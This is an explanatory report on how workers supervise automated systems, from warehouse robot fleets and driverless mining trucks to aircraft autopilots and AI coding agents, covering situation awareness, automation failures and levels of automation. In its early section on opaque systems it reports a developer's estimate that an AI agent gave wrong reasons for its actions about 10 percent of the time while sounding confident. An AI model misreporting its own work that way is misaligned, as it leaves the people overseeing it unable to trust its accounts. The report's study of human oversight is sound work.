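# How workers keep control and awareness when they supervise automated and robotic systems they do not fully understand

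## The supervising worker's job and why it is hard

Supervisory control is work in which a person sets goals for a machine, watches it carry them out, and steps in when needed. The person no longer does the task by hand but is still responsible for the result. Researchers have studied the job for more than forty years, mostly in cockpits, power stations and chemical plants. People in many other trades are now starting to do it too, because of robots and artificial intelligence (AI).

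In a hypothetical warehouse, sixty wheeled robots carry goods between the storage aisles and the packing stations, and one worker supervises them from a control desk above the floor. At the start of the shift, she tells the fleet software which orders have to leave first and which aisles are closed. The software then assigns the trips and picks the routes. She follows the robots on a map, with a queue of alerts and a few camera feeds. On most days she rarely intervenes, but if a robot gets stuck or the software sends robots where they should not go, she can reroute them, drive one by remote control, or stop the whole fleet.

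Process plants are the classic real example. Lisanne Bainbridge, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), described plants where normal running and shut-down might be automatic, while operators still handled start-up and abnormal conditions. *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*, by Evans, describes a newer example in which Rio Tinto's controllers near Perth Airport watch driverless mining trucks more than 1,500 km away. Evans puts the number of such trucks in surface mines worldwide at over 3,800 by 2025. In software teams, programmers hand tasks to AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out many steps on their own, and then check the code that comes back. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study of more than twenty companies, found the same shift toward delegating and checking among professional and technical workers wherever their employers had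 brought in generative AI.

### What the worker has to keep in her head

To step in at the right moment, the worker needs situation awareness. The researcher Mica Endsley divides it into three levels: perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means for the task, and anticipating what will happen next. Suppose boxes fall off a pallet in aisle 6. The worker perceives that three dots on her map have stopped moving. Stopped dots look the same whether the robots are stuck or waiting their turn, so she checks the camera. She then understands that boxes are blocking the aisle and that the stopped robots are carrying orders for the four o'clock truck. She anticipates that the software will soon send the other robots through aisle 7, where two colleagues are picking goods by hand.

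A supervising worker needs a mental model, a working picture of how a machine behaves and when it goes wrong. Programmers who supervise agents build these models too. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers. One described becoming more familiar with what the agent gets wrong and what it nearly always gets right, which helped the developer decide how much guidance to give.

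Supervisors struggle to build a mental model of an opaque system, meaning a machine whose reasons for acting they cannot see or follow, even when they can see what it does. The warehouse map, for example, shows where every robot is but not why the software sent it there. Printed explanations do not necessarily solve the problem. Another developer in the same interviews estimated that the agent gave the wrong reasons for its actions about 10 percent of the time, but always sounded confident.

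The worker watches for automation failure, which is any case in which the machine does not do what the situation requires, whether it breaks, misreads its inputs or meets a case outside its design. This definition is deliberately broad because the worker may have to act even when no part has broken, such as when the software routes robots past two people in aisle 7 exactly as its programmers intended.

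In what is called the out-of-the-loop problem, people who have been watching a machine tend to act more slowly and less well at that point than people who have been doing the task themselves. One of the developers wanted to change just a font size in code that an agent had written, and spent "quite a bit of time" working out how the code fitted together, whereas someone who had written it would have known where to look.

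The interviews are weak evidence of how common this is, because 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers and the interviews covered the agents of summer 2025. The developers also said they rarely watched an agent while it ran. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers had divided the work into pieces small enough to check afterwards. If so, not watching becomes riskier as people give agents longer tasks.

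### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that good automation can leave a person badly placed to supervise it. In her account, a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks that "the designer cannot think how to automate". The operators must then watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, whether or not people are good at these jobs.

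When a machine takes over routine work, workers lose the practice that work gave them. Bainbridge cites studies of operators moving a plant to a new level of output. Experienced operators brought the output smoothly to the target with few adjustments, while under novices it swung above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has only been monitoring may perform like a novice when a fault occurs. Swings in output make the problem worse, because the operator cannot tell whether a fault in the plant or their own last adjustment caused them. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people recall best what they use often and do not retain classroom lessons without practical exercises.

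Even a skilled operator needs to know the plant's current state. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to take over at once doesn't have that time and has to make decisions with whatever information is available.

Operators usually have to take over from the machine when something has gone wrong. The situation then calls for unusual actions, so the operator ought to be more skilled and less busy than average. But years of watching have eroded the operator's skills, and the fault adds to the workload.

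A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, yet asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this monitoring "an impossible task". It is also hard to keep paying attention to a screen on which almost nothing happens.

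*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument based on other people's studies. It gives no figures for how fast skill fades or how much practice would preserve it, and an employer would need both. The argument also has less force for processes that are simple and inexpensive to shut down, which Bainbridge herself advises shutting down automatically. A warehouse fleet is closer to this case than an aircraft in flight is, because robots can usually just stand still. But it still takes skill to find the fault and get sixty robots moving again while the trucks wait.

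She suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The same problem could now arise in mining. Evans reports that many of the people supervising autonomous equipment at Newmont's Boddington gold mine used to drive trucks or operate drills. Their replacements may not have that experience.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents and think the supervisor's position is worse there. Agents produce plans, tool calls and text faster than anyone can read them. They are also meant to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance everything they might do or every way they might fail. A chemical plant operator could at least learn what course a batch was supposed to follow, but there is often no such reference for an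 agent's work. This is a position paper, and they describe the evidence that people lose skill by using agents as still emerging. The point about lacking a reference does not depend on that evidence.

### Three ways to fail

If the fleet software wrongly marks aisle 6 as clear, the worker could let robots drive into the boxes there for quite different reasons.

She may not have been following the situation, because she was dealing with alerts from the packing stations and never looked at the camera for aisle 6. She may have deferred to the machine, seeing the boxes on the camera but assuming the picture was old because the software showed the aisle as clear. Or she may have lost the skill. In that case she saw the boxes, trusted what she saw, and took over a robot by remote control to bring it out, but hit the racking because she had not driven one for a year.

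An investigator who sees only the damage could write "operator error" in all three cases, but each calls for a different remedy. A worker who missed the camera picture needs a better display or fewer competing duties. One who saw it but deferred to the software needs to know when the software is likely to be wrong, and needs the authority to overrule it. The worker who hit the racking needs more driving practice, which would not help the other two.

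Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army Research Laboratory report on air defence, sort the problems of supervisory control into two groups, loss of situation awareness and decay of skill. Their main example suggests a third problem, over-reliance on the machine. In both Gulf wars, crews monitored the Patriot missile system while it engaged ballistic missiles fully automatically. It succeeded against the missiles but also fired on friendly forces, which they attribute to wrongly classified radar tracks. When a track is wrongly labelled, the crew needs to be willing to go against the label, as well as having awareness and skill. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, call this over-reliance automation bias and note that it can persist even when other information contradicts the machine.

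The three failures can make one another worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes reviewers who first trust the output too much, then stop keeping up their understanding of the task, and may eventually lose the knowledge they need to check the output. A worker at that stage needs more than one remedy.

### What the supervision is for

An employer also has to decide what the supervising worker should achieve. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which someone is assigned to monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. The paper measures the effectiveness of oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, and it names three aims, each more demanding than the last.

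In handover, the worker takes control when the machine fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. In the warehouse, a robot reports that it cannot find a way out of an aisle, and the worker drives it out. In error detection, the worker has to notice that the machine is doing something wrong and decide whether to overrule it, as with the aisle wrongly marked clear. Synergy is even more demanding, because the worker has to step in when the software is wrong and leave it alone when it is right, well enough that the two together do better than either would alone. Needless interventions count against the worker here, since repeatedly rerouting robots that were on a good route also adds risk.

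The order of difficulty seems right for noticing problems, because a robot that asks for help has already detected one, whereas an undetected error triggers no alert. The order is less convincing for acting on problems. Taking control with a few seconds' warning, when out of practice, could easily be harder than finding a mistake in a report with a whole afternoon to look for it. Gaube and colleagues do require that the person taking over have enough situation awareness to do so safely, but Bainbridge expected the watcher to lack that awareness. Gaube and colleagues also warn that bad arrangements can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

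### Accidents in the air

These problems also occur in real operations, and aviation has kept the best records of them. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, lists 26 accidents and incidents between 1972 and 2013 in which automation played a part. Endsley reviewed the list in 2024 and judged that 58 percent (about 15 events) involved a loss of awareness in crews who were out of the loop, 27 percent (about 7) involved confusion about what the automation was doing, and 36 percent (about 9) involved trouble directing it. The percentages total more than 100 because some events involved more than one problem.

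The list includes only events that involved automation, so 58 percent is a share of automation accidents rather than of all accidents, and it does not measure how many crashes automation has prevented. All but two of the events happened before 1997. Lost awareness is also hard to separate from confusion, because Endsley counts understanding as a level of awareness. Endsley has no category for lost skill, although Gawron names skill degradation among the recurring problems, along with poor vigilance, trust in automation and complacency (checking a machine less often than its risk of failure warrants).

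The list does show that trained professionals got into these situations in real aircraft. Near Miami in 1972, a crew became absorbed in a landing gear problem. A light push on the control wheel had switched off the function that held their altitude, they did not hear the warning, and the aeroplane crashed. In 1985, an engine on a China Airlines 747 lost power during automatic flight. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limits, which hid the approaching loss of control from the crew. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft went into a steep dive before the crew recovered. Bainbridge had warned two years earlier that automatic control can camouflage a failure by correcting for it until it is too late.

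Similar cases have begun to appear in mining. *Assessing Situation Awareness In Automated Mining Systems To Improve Safety And Productivity* (Codoceo-Contreras, Hassall and Lynas) links Australian incidents involving driverless trucks and drills between 2010 and 2021 to lost situation awareness, over-trust, poor communication and heavier workload.

Counts of lapses in awareness are probably too low when they rely on self-reports. In a 1996 study that Gawron draws on, a US Federal Aviation Administration team found that only 6 percent of reports cited crews losing track of which mode the automation was in. The team had expected more, and suggested that the figure was low because it is hard to report something one was not aware of.

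## Working out what the supervisor must notice, know and be able to do

Accident records show what supervisors missed in the past. Before anyone chooses screens or writes a training course for a new supervising job, the employer should work out what the worker will need to notice. Otherwise the screens will show whatever data the machine produces, and the course will follow the manufacturer's manual.

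### Listing the failures

The first step is to list the automation failures that the employer expects the worker to catch. In the warehouse, the list could start with these six:

- A part breaks down. A wheel motor burns out and the robot stops in an aisle.
- A sensor supplies bad input. Dust on a robot's laser scanner makes an empty aisle look blocked.
- The machine works outside the range its makers tested. A new supplier wraps its pallets in shiny film, which the scanners have never had to deal with.
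- The machine is in the wrong mode. The day shift has arrived, but the fleet is still in night mode, which lets robots use the walkways.
- Communication fails. A robot loses its radio link, and its dot stays on the map at its last known position.
- The machine gives a confident wrong answer and no alarm sounds. The software marks aisle 6 as clear while boxes are lying in it.

The supervisor must notice more than broken parts. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) points out that aircraft automation can perform as designed and still produce a safety event.

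People who know the site can add cases a manufacturer would not think of. Medojevic, Bogg and colleagues, in *Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios for Automated Vehicles*, interviewed 13 local safety experts at an exhibition centre in Birmingham to collect real situations where a remote operator might have to step in. In a warehouse, pickers probably know which pallets tend to shed boxes. The list will still be incomplete, and Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, note that operators are there partly for the situations designers failed to foresee.

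For each failure, the employer then writes down what evidence would reveal it, whether that evidence is independent of the machine, what the worker has to decide, and what she can do. Gaube and colleagues make a similar point about error detection: it depends on how detectable the error is, how capable the person is of identifying it, and how well the available interventions work. For three of the warehouse failures, the result might look like this:

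| Failure | Evidence | Independent of the fleet software? | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot loses its radio link | Time since its last signal; camera picture | The signal time is not; the camera is | Which robots can safely keep running near it? | Close the aisle to other robots and send a colleague |
| A robot misjudges its own position | Map shows aisle 12, camera shows aisle 11 | The map is not; the camera is | Is one robot lost, or are the positions of others wrong too? | Stop that robot, or the whole fleet if others are affected |
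| The software marks a blocked aisle as clear | Boxes visible on camera; a call from a picker | Yes, unless the software uses the same camera | Where should the traffic go instead? | Close the aisle and check who is working in the next one |

Filling in the table exposes gaps. For example, the worker usually deals with a stuck robot by driving it remotely, which she cannot do when the radio link is down. The employer therefore needs somebody on the floor who can reach the robot before it causes harm.

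Independence matters because a machine working from bad data will usually display the same bad data to its supervisor. Van Paassen and colleagues discuss the Boeing 737 MAX. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, a sign of an approaching stall. In the two fatal crashes, Lion Air's and Ethiopian Airlines', the sensor indicated a steep angle from the start of the flight, while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally. A person who saw both facts could have concluded that the sensor had failed, but the pilots' instruments did not display its reading. To catch a bad input, a supervisor needs to see both the data the machine is using and independent data to compare it with.

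This reconstruction relies on hindsight, and evidence on a screen would not have been enough by itself. The faulty instruments set off a stream of other alarms, so the crews were already diagnosing several problems when MCAS acted. Boeing's revised software compares readings from two sensors and does not activate MCAS if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. Having a machine make such a comparison, where it can, is probably better than asking a busy person to do it.

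If a row has no independent evidence or no workable action, the employer can add a camera, change the machine, or make someone else responsible for handling that failure. Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who oversee single outputs in real time from those who look for problems across many outputs. For instance, a gradual worsening of the software's routes might be invisible from the desk on any one day but obvious in a month of delivery times, so whoever analyses those times should be responsible for catching it.

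### The dispute over classifying failures

Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) argue in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* that researchers have defined automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. They offer a classification that an employer could use to check a list of possible failures for omissions. An elementary failure is the isolated failure of a component, such as malfunctioning control hardware. In a systemic failure, parts of the automation interact badly, or the automation works as intended in conditions it was not built for. The autopilot that hid the 747's engine trouble in 1985 is an example of systemic failure. A breakdown in human-automation interaction comes from a poor fit between the machine and its user, such as a mode that the operator cannot see. They put human and organisational slips and misconceptions in a separate category.

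Endsley objected that the scheme mixes causes with effects. For example, it classes accidentally switching the automation on or off as a human slip, but a badly designed control may cause that slip. Similarly, an operator's wrong mental model could come from poor training, which falls under slips, or from needlessly complicated automation, which falls under interaction breakdowns. She also argued that classifying problems as slips blames the operator for what designers and managers created, and that there was no evidence that people respond differently to the scheme's 13 kinds of failure.

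In the 1972 crash near Miami, the altitude function was accidentally switched off. Skraaning and Jamieson class this as a slip, although the designers had made the function easy to switch off.

Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they wanted to help researchers stage more realistic failures in experiments, not to trace causes. They pointed out that they had already named poor usability, inadequate training and excessive workload in their slips category. This fairly answers the charge that every entry blames the operator, though they still reworded some entries. They also accepted that they had no evidence of different effects on human performance. Endsley's point about causes still holds for anyone who uses the scheme to investigate accidents or choose remedies. An employer can avoid the problem by recording what the machine did in one column and the possible reasons in another. For example,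 "Fleet in night mode during the day shift" describes a failure without assuming that the worker forgot to change the setting.

### From goals to information

The worker also makes decisions when nothing has failed, so a list of failures does not cover everything she needs to know. Goal-directed task analysis starts from her goals instead. Jones and Endsley describe the method in *Protocols for CTA*, a guide to analysing mental work. The analyst identifies the worker's overall goal, divides it into main goals (typically three to six) and then into subgoals, lists the decisions each subgoal requires, and then lists the information each decision requires.

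A goal in this method is something that takes thought to achieve, such as "Get the orders to the trucks on time." That goal would remain if the employer bought different software, but the task "Answer the alert" would disappear. Decisions take the form of questions, usually ones that can't be answered yes or no. "How will the blockage affect the four o'clock truck?" qualifies because the worker must combine several pieces of information to answer it, while "Is aisle 6 blocked?" requires only one.

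The analyst sorts the information by the three levels of situation awareness. To answer the question about the truck, the worker has to perceive which robots have stopped and what they are carrying. She has to understand which orders are at risk and how much traffic the other aisles can take. She also has to anticipate when the diverted robots will reach the packing stations, which depends partly on how long it takes to clear the boxes.

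The fleet software may not have information on how long that will take. Jones and Endsley would list the information anyway, because they ask what the person would ideally know rather than what current technology can supply. A radio call to a colleague in the aisle might be enough to find out.

Most of the material comes from interviews with people who do the job. In *Goal Directed Task Analysis*, Dulude (2024) asked other practitioners how they turn interviews into a hierarchy of goals. Endsley answered that her team drafts the hierarchy from the first interview, observation and background knowledge, then uses later interviews to fill gaps and restructure it. One interview is not enough because experts tend to concentrate on different goals.

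A new job may not have any experts yet. *Situation awareness information requirement for marine engine room monitoring* (Han, Abeysiriwardhane and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the future job of monitoring autonomous ships' engine rooms from a control centre on shore. An early analysis gives designers a starting point, but the employer should revise it once people have done the job for a while. Comparing the finished hierarchy with the failure table can also reveal gaps. If the camera in aisle 6 appears in the table but not in the hierarchy, the analyst has probably missed a decision.

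### How much the worker needs to know

The analysis can produce far more information than anyone can follow at once, and it does not rank the goals, because priorities change with the situation. Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, reject the common assumption that a supervisor should know everything at all times. They interviewed 16 people who had worked repeatedly with robots, in settings including search-and-rescue exercises, apple picking, mine inspection by drone and aircraft manufacturing.

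Senaratne and colleagues distinguish the awareness a person has from the awareness the work requires at that moment. Fourteen interviewees said that difficult or critical tasks required more awareness, and eight said that having more robots did. Less was required when a capable robot was working in familiar surroundings. Interviewees who worked with several robots said they needed a general picture of the mission because they could not follow each robot in detail. Some made sure never to leave any robot unchecked for more than a certain number of minutes.

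Eleven people described acting late because they had missed or misunderstood something. One was slow to take over a drone that could no longer determine its position. Others took the wrong action. In the aircraft factory, someone thought a motionless robot was broken when it was planning its next move, and disrupted the work by stepping in. Search-and-rescue operators described forcing a slow robot up a rocky slope, where it rolled over.

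The interviews give less support to the idea that knowing too much does harm. The interviewees agreed that nobody needs every detail, but gave no specific examples of trouble caused by excess awareness. All 16 agreed that the requirement changes over time, but the researchers started from that hypothesis and asked how the requirement fluctuated, so the agreement isn't decisive. Fourteen of the 16 worked in robotics research or engineering, and the largest team had six robots. With sixty robots, the warehouse worker would probably have to track aisles rather than individual robots, and look at a single robot only when something about it seemed wrong.

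The interviews also suggest what understanding an opaque system can involve. Eight people linked their awareness to their mental models of the robots. With an accurate model, they could tell in advance where a robot would struggle. A drone operator with an inaccurate model assumed that the fail-safes would always work, and was late to bring the drone back when its battery ran low. The operator needed to know the drone's limits, which does not require reading its code. In the warehouse, the equivalent would be knowing that shiny film confuses the scanners, that the software is slow to register boxes on the floor, and that a robot standing at a crossing is usually waiting its turn.

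Knowing a fact about a robot's inner workings can occasionally help an operator. The arm of an apple-picking robot sometimes took strange paths because its software calculated eight possible routes and chose one at random. An operator who knows this will not waste time looking for a fault, and does not need to follow the calculation.

Knowledge of typical errors comes from errors people have already seen, so it offers little help with a new kind of failure. A software update can also make it out of date overnight. The worker therefore still needs evidence from outside the machine.

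### Four conditions for effective oversight

A worker can have all the right information and still be unable to prevent harm. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has the power to change the outcome (causal power), knows enough about the situation (epistemic access), can decide what to do and follow through (self-control), and wants to do the job properly (fitting intentions).

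The warehouse worker appears to have causal power, since she can reroute robots, drive them or stop the fleet. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that does not work, so the employer should check what happens after she uses each control. If the software restores the old route a minute later, or if she may stop the fleet only after reaching a manager by phone, she has less power than she appears to have.

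A supervisor can have epistemic access without perfect knowledge, but she must know what an intervention will lead to, which is easy to overlook. Closing aisle 6 keeps the robots out of the boxes but may send them into aisle 7, where her colleagues are picking. She has epistemic access only if she can find out who is in aisle 7.

The job is probably weakest on self-control. Sterz and colleagues describe almost the same case, in which overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles could be so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander and the oversight would fail. "Self-control" is an unfortunate name for this because it suggests a fault in the worker, but if any normal person would lose focus, the employer has to change the job.

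A supervisor's good intentions may conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who has to guard against unfair hiring software while inviting only the strongest candidates. A warehouse worker whose bonus depends on the number of orders shipped has a similar reason to hesitate before stopping the robot fleet. Having to justify each intervention in writing could make her more careful or discourage her from intervening at all. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers may not be able to prevent bad intentions, but satisfying work could make suitable intentions more likely.

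Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for reducing the risk. It follows that a worker who lacks one of them is not responsible for the failure she missed, whatever her contract states. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. This result concerns how people see their own part in an accident and does not show that a worker who meets all four conditions will catch more failures.

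The four conditions come from conceptual analysis, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is sufficient, because that depends on the context. An employer can decide what is sufficient by checking the conditions against each row of the failure table rather than against the job as a whole. The same worker might meet all four for a robot that has lost its radio link, because the map shows her how long it has been out of contact and she has a colleague to send. She might fail the second condition for an aisle wrongly marked clear, because no camera covers it.

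## Choosing which tasks to automate and how far

An employer who has listed the failures knows what the worker must notice and be able to do in response. Whether she can do this depends partly on how much of the work the machine does, so the employer should decide how to divide the work before buying the software, or at least before accepting the supplier's default settings.

### Stages and levels

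In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed describing automation by the part of human thinking it takes over. They distinguished four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing what to do, and acting. In a hospital, one machine might alert staff to abnormal symptoms, a second diagnose the patient from them, a third recommend a treatment, and an automatic pump deliver the drug.

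*What to Automate* (Taylor, 2013) defines the level of automation as the division of control between the person and the machine, with the machine controlling more at higher levels. At the choosing stage, a machine at a low level offers the person some options. At a higher level it picks one and goes ahead unless the person vetoes it, and at the highest level it decides alone. The level can differ between stages, so a doctor may still choose the treatment after a fully automatic diagnosis.

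In the warehouse, the work divides like this:

| Stage | Fleet software | Worker |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Tracks every robot and order | Looks at cameras, takes calls from pickers |
| Interpreting it | Marks aisles as clear or blocked, raises alerts | Works out what a blockage means for the trucks |
| Choosing | Assigns trips and picks routes | Sets priorities, closes aisles, reroutes robots |
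| Acting | Drives the robots | Drives a stuck robot by remote control, stops the fleet |

The software operates at a high level of automation in all four rows. In principle the worker can veto any route, but a robot has usually set off before she has looked at the route, so the software alone decides individual trips.

Researchers combine stages and levels into the degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does, from gathering information to deciding and acting. One machine has a higher degree of automation than another if it works at a higher level in the same stage or also takes over a later stage. This definition doesn't measure how far apart two machines are, and it can't rank every pair. For example, it doesn't rank a program that reads all the camera pictures by itself but leaves the routes to the worker against one that leaves the pictures to her but suggests routes.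 An employer comparing products should therefore look at each stage separately.

### When the machine stops helping

Endsley and Kiris published an early experiment on these levels in 1995. They gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a decision. They compared five ways of sharing control: the person decided without help, the system recommended a decision, the system acted once the person agreed, the system acted unless the person objected, or the system decided alone. Then the expert system failed, and people had to make the decisions themselves.

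People who had been relying on the system took longer to decide after it failed, and their slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. Sharing control at an intermediate level reduced the loss of awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had gone from actively working out decisions to passively receiving them. A later analysis of their results found no link between the level of automation and perceived workload, so the people with more automation had lost awareness without feeling that the job was easier.

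The failure in this experiment was obvious because the help stopped. The warehouse equivalent is the fleet software going down, when everyone knows that something is wrong. The experiment is less useful for predicting what happens when the software wrongly marks aisle 6 as clear.

Two years later, Kaber and Endsley compared ten levels of automation in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*. Thirty students had to remove coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre. There were too many to remove in time, so the students had to set priorities. In some trials the automation cut out three times, for a minute each time, and in others the screen froze while the students answered questions about the situation.

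Students recovered most slowly at two levels of automation that let them line up boxes in advance for the computer to process. The computer made the choices at one of these levels, while at the other the students did all the planning and choosing and the computer only carried out their instructions. The results do not follow a simple scale from low to high automation. Kaber and Endsley suggest that queuing drew the students' attention to future boxes and away from what was happening on the screen. The warehouse worker does something similar when she enters the day's priorities at the start of her shift and lets the software work through them.

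The students also understood the state of their tasks better when the computer made or helped make the choices than when they did everything by hand. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to the lower workload, which gave the students more time to look. So automation can improve awareness if people use the time it frees to watch their tasks.

### The lumberjack effect

Single experiments of this size can give conflicting results, so Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 of them in a 2014 meta-analysis. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. Few reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment, treating two conditions as tied unless they differed significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how far two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to +1. Here, +1 would mean that every step up in automation went with a higher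 score.

| Measure | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Wickens, a member of the team, named this pattern the lumberjack effect because, with tall trees, "the higher they are, the farther they fall". The claim is that the more a machine does, the better the results while it works and the worse they are when it fails. This does not mean that failures become more frequent, or that automation does more harm than good overall. An employer can accept the claim and still automate if failures are rare enough or do little enough harm.

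Six of the experiments compared a machine that only gathered or interpreted information with one that also chose what to do. The trade-off was much steeper in these experiments, with a tau of +0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues' explanation is that people remember what they have produced themselves better than what they have been given, so a person who chooses the actions keeps a better picture of the situation. They recommend that people keep some part in choosing and acting where takeovers matter. They also reject the popular rule that a medium degree of automation is best, because they found no degree below which the benefits came without drawbacks.

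It is sensible to be careful when automation moves from interpreting to choosing, but there is less evidence for this than the −0.90 figure suggests. Going by the results listed for each experiment, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from a Berlin group that included two of the meta-analysis's authors. The students who queued boxes also did badly after a failure, although they had chosen every box themselves. Choosing may help only if the person chooses at the time, with the current situation in view.

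An average tau measures how consistently results rank in one direction, but not how much worse people perform, which an employer would need to know to weigh the drawbacks. The significance tests were also one-sided, with the direction of each effect assumed in advance. That is defensible for a prediction made beforehand, but in two-sided tests the results for breakdowns and for awareness would both miss the usual threshold for significance. The awareness figure combines direct tests of what people knew with errors such as following wrong advice, which someone can do while fully aware of the situation.

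### Whether trained crews are different

Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the same trade-off among professionals, who have more experience to draw on than students in a laboratory, and did not find it. In a realistic nuclear power simulator, eight crews of three experienced operators worked through a checklist with four degrees of automated help. Every scenario included a valve that stayed open, and more automation did not make the crews noticeably worse at handling this fault.

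Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Response to Kaber*, question more generally whether experimental results can predict how people will perform in a reasonably complex system. Following the sociologist Charles Perrow, they hold that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind. If so, a rule found in experiments with boxes on a screen may not hold in a control room, however many such experiments confirm it. They would rather study complex settings directly and draw design principles from what happens there.

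Wickens and colleagues replied to Jamieson and Skraaning's study in 2020, and Endsley did in 2024. With eight crews, the study had only eight results per condition, which is too few to detect any but large differences. The crews met a stuck valve in all four scenarios, so they were probably expecting it after the first. To measure awareness, Jamieson and Skraaning asked the operators at the end of each scenario to rate the importance of eight plant readings. Nobody had validated this measure, and by the end the operators may have worked out what they had not understood when the valve failed. Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that the operators had rated the highly automated conditions poorly.

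Endsley sided with Jamieson and Skraaning on one point. Wickens and colleagues had objected that the valve had failed rather than the automation. Endsley considered the scenario representative of many real failures, in which the automation keeps running even though something in the underlying system has gone wrong.

Endsley also suggested why a checklist might not show the effect. Automation tends to do more harm when people control something continuously or when other tasks compete for their attention, and the crews had no competing tasks. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, supports the point about other tasks. It reports that drivers who do something else while automation is on have lower awareness than drivers who steer and brake themselves. The warehouse worker has a competing task too, because she also answers alerts from the packing stations.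 If her manager uses the time the software saves to give her more such duties, she will not spend it watching the fleet.

The criticisms show that the nuclear experiment could easily have missed a real effect, but not that the effect exists among trained crews, for which the evidence is poor. Endsley cites three other small experiments whose results were in the predicted direction but not statistically significant, with p-values of 0.07, 0.14 and 0.16. One of them had six participants, which is too few to support the lumberjack effect, just as the nuclear experiment's eight crews were too few to disprove it. The largest of the three tested 20 experienced air traffic controllers. It seems to be the only one of the nine breakdown experiments in the meta-analysis that used professionals, and Onnasch and colleagues recorded it as showing no relation between the degree of automation and performance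 after a breakdown.

Endsley also cites aircraft accidents, which show that experienced crews do lose track of what an automatic system is doing. The accidents cannot show that the same crews would have done better with a lower degree of automation, because there are no matching flights to compare. Endsley describes the lumberjack effect as probabilistic, so a few experiments that do not find it do not refute it. That is reasonable, but it means that only larger experiments with professionals could settle the argument.

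People who have handed a task to a machine, including professionals, often do worse when they suddenly have to do it themselves. But it is unproven that each further step of automation makes experienced workers in complicated plants worse by some regular amount. An employer can use the degree of automation to decide which arrangements to test, but not to predict how workers will perform.

### Comparing the choices

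Engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre, compared several arrangements in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015). Sixteen laboratory employees, four of whom had operated a process plant before, ran a simulated chemical plant, keeping seven levels, temperatures and concentrations within set limits. Each trained until they could run the simulation for ten minutes without a safety shutdown, and each spent about ten hours in the study.

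They worked in four ways. In the first they did everything by hand. In the second, the software proposed a correction whenever a reading was about to leave its limits, and carried it out if they consented. In the third, they could hand sections of the plant to the software and take them back. In the fourth, the software ran everything and they intervened when it failed. From time to time a customer changed an order, which was normal business, or a fault occurred. A pump might slow down without any warning, for example. The table shows how many seconds of the following minute the plant spent outside its limits, on average:

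| Arrangement | After a changed order | After a fault |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Software acts with consent | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Person hands sections over | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Fully automatic | 1.0 | 16.7 |

The two columns run in opposite directions, as the lumberjack effect predicts. The participants met a fault about every ten minutes, so they must have expected faults as much as the nuclear crews did, yet the difference still appeared. This weakens Endsley's argument that expecting the fault could have hidden the effect. However, running the plant also required continuous control, which Endsley considers more vulnerable.

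Le Blanc and colleagues give averages without significance tests, and participants varied widely. After a fault, the best averaged 2 seconds outside the limits and the worst 35. Part of the gap between arrangements is the time participants needed to switch a software-controlled pump to manual before correcting it, which has nothing to do with awareness. Scores on the awareness questions were close to the maximum under every arrangement, so they cannot explain the gap.

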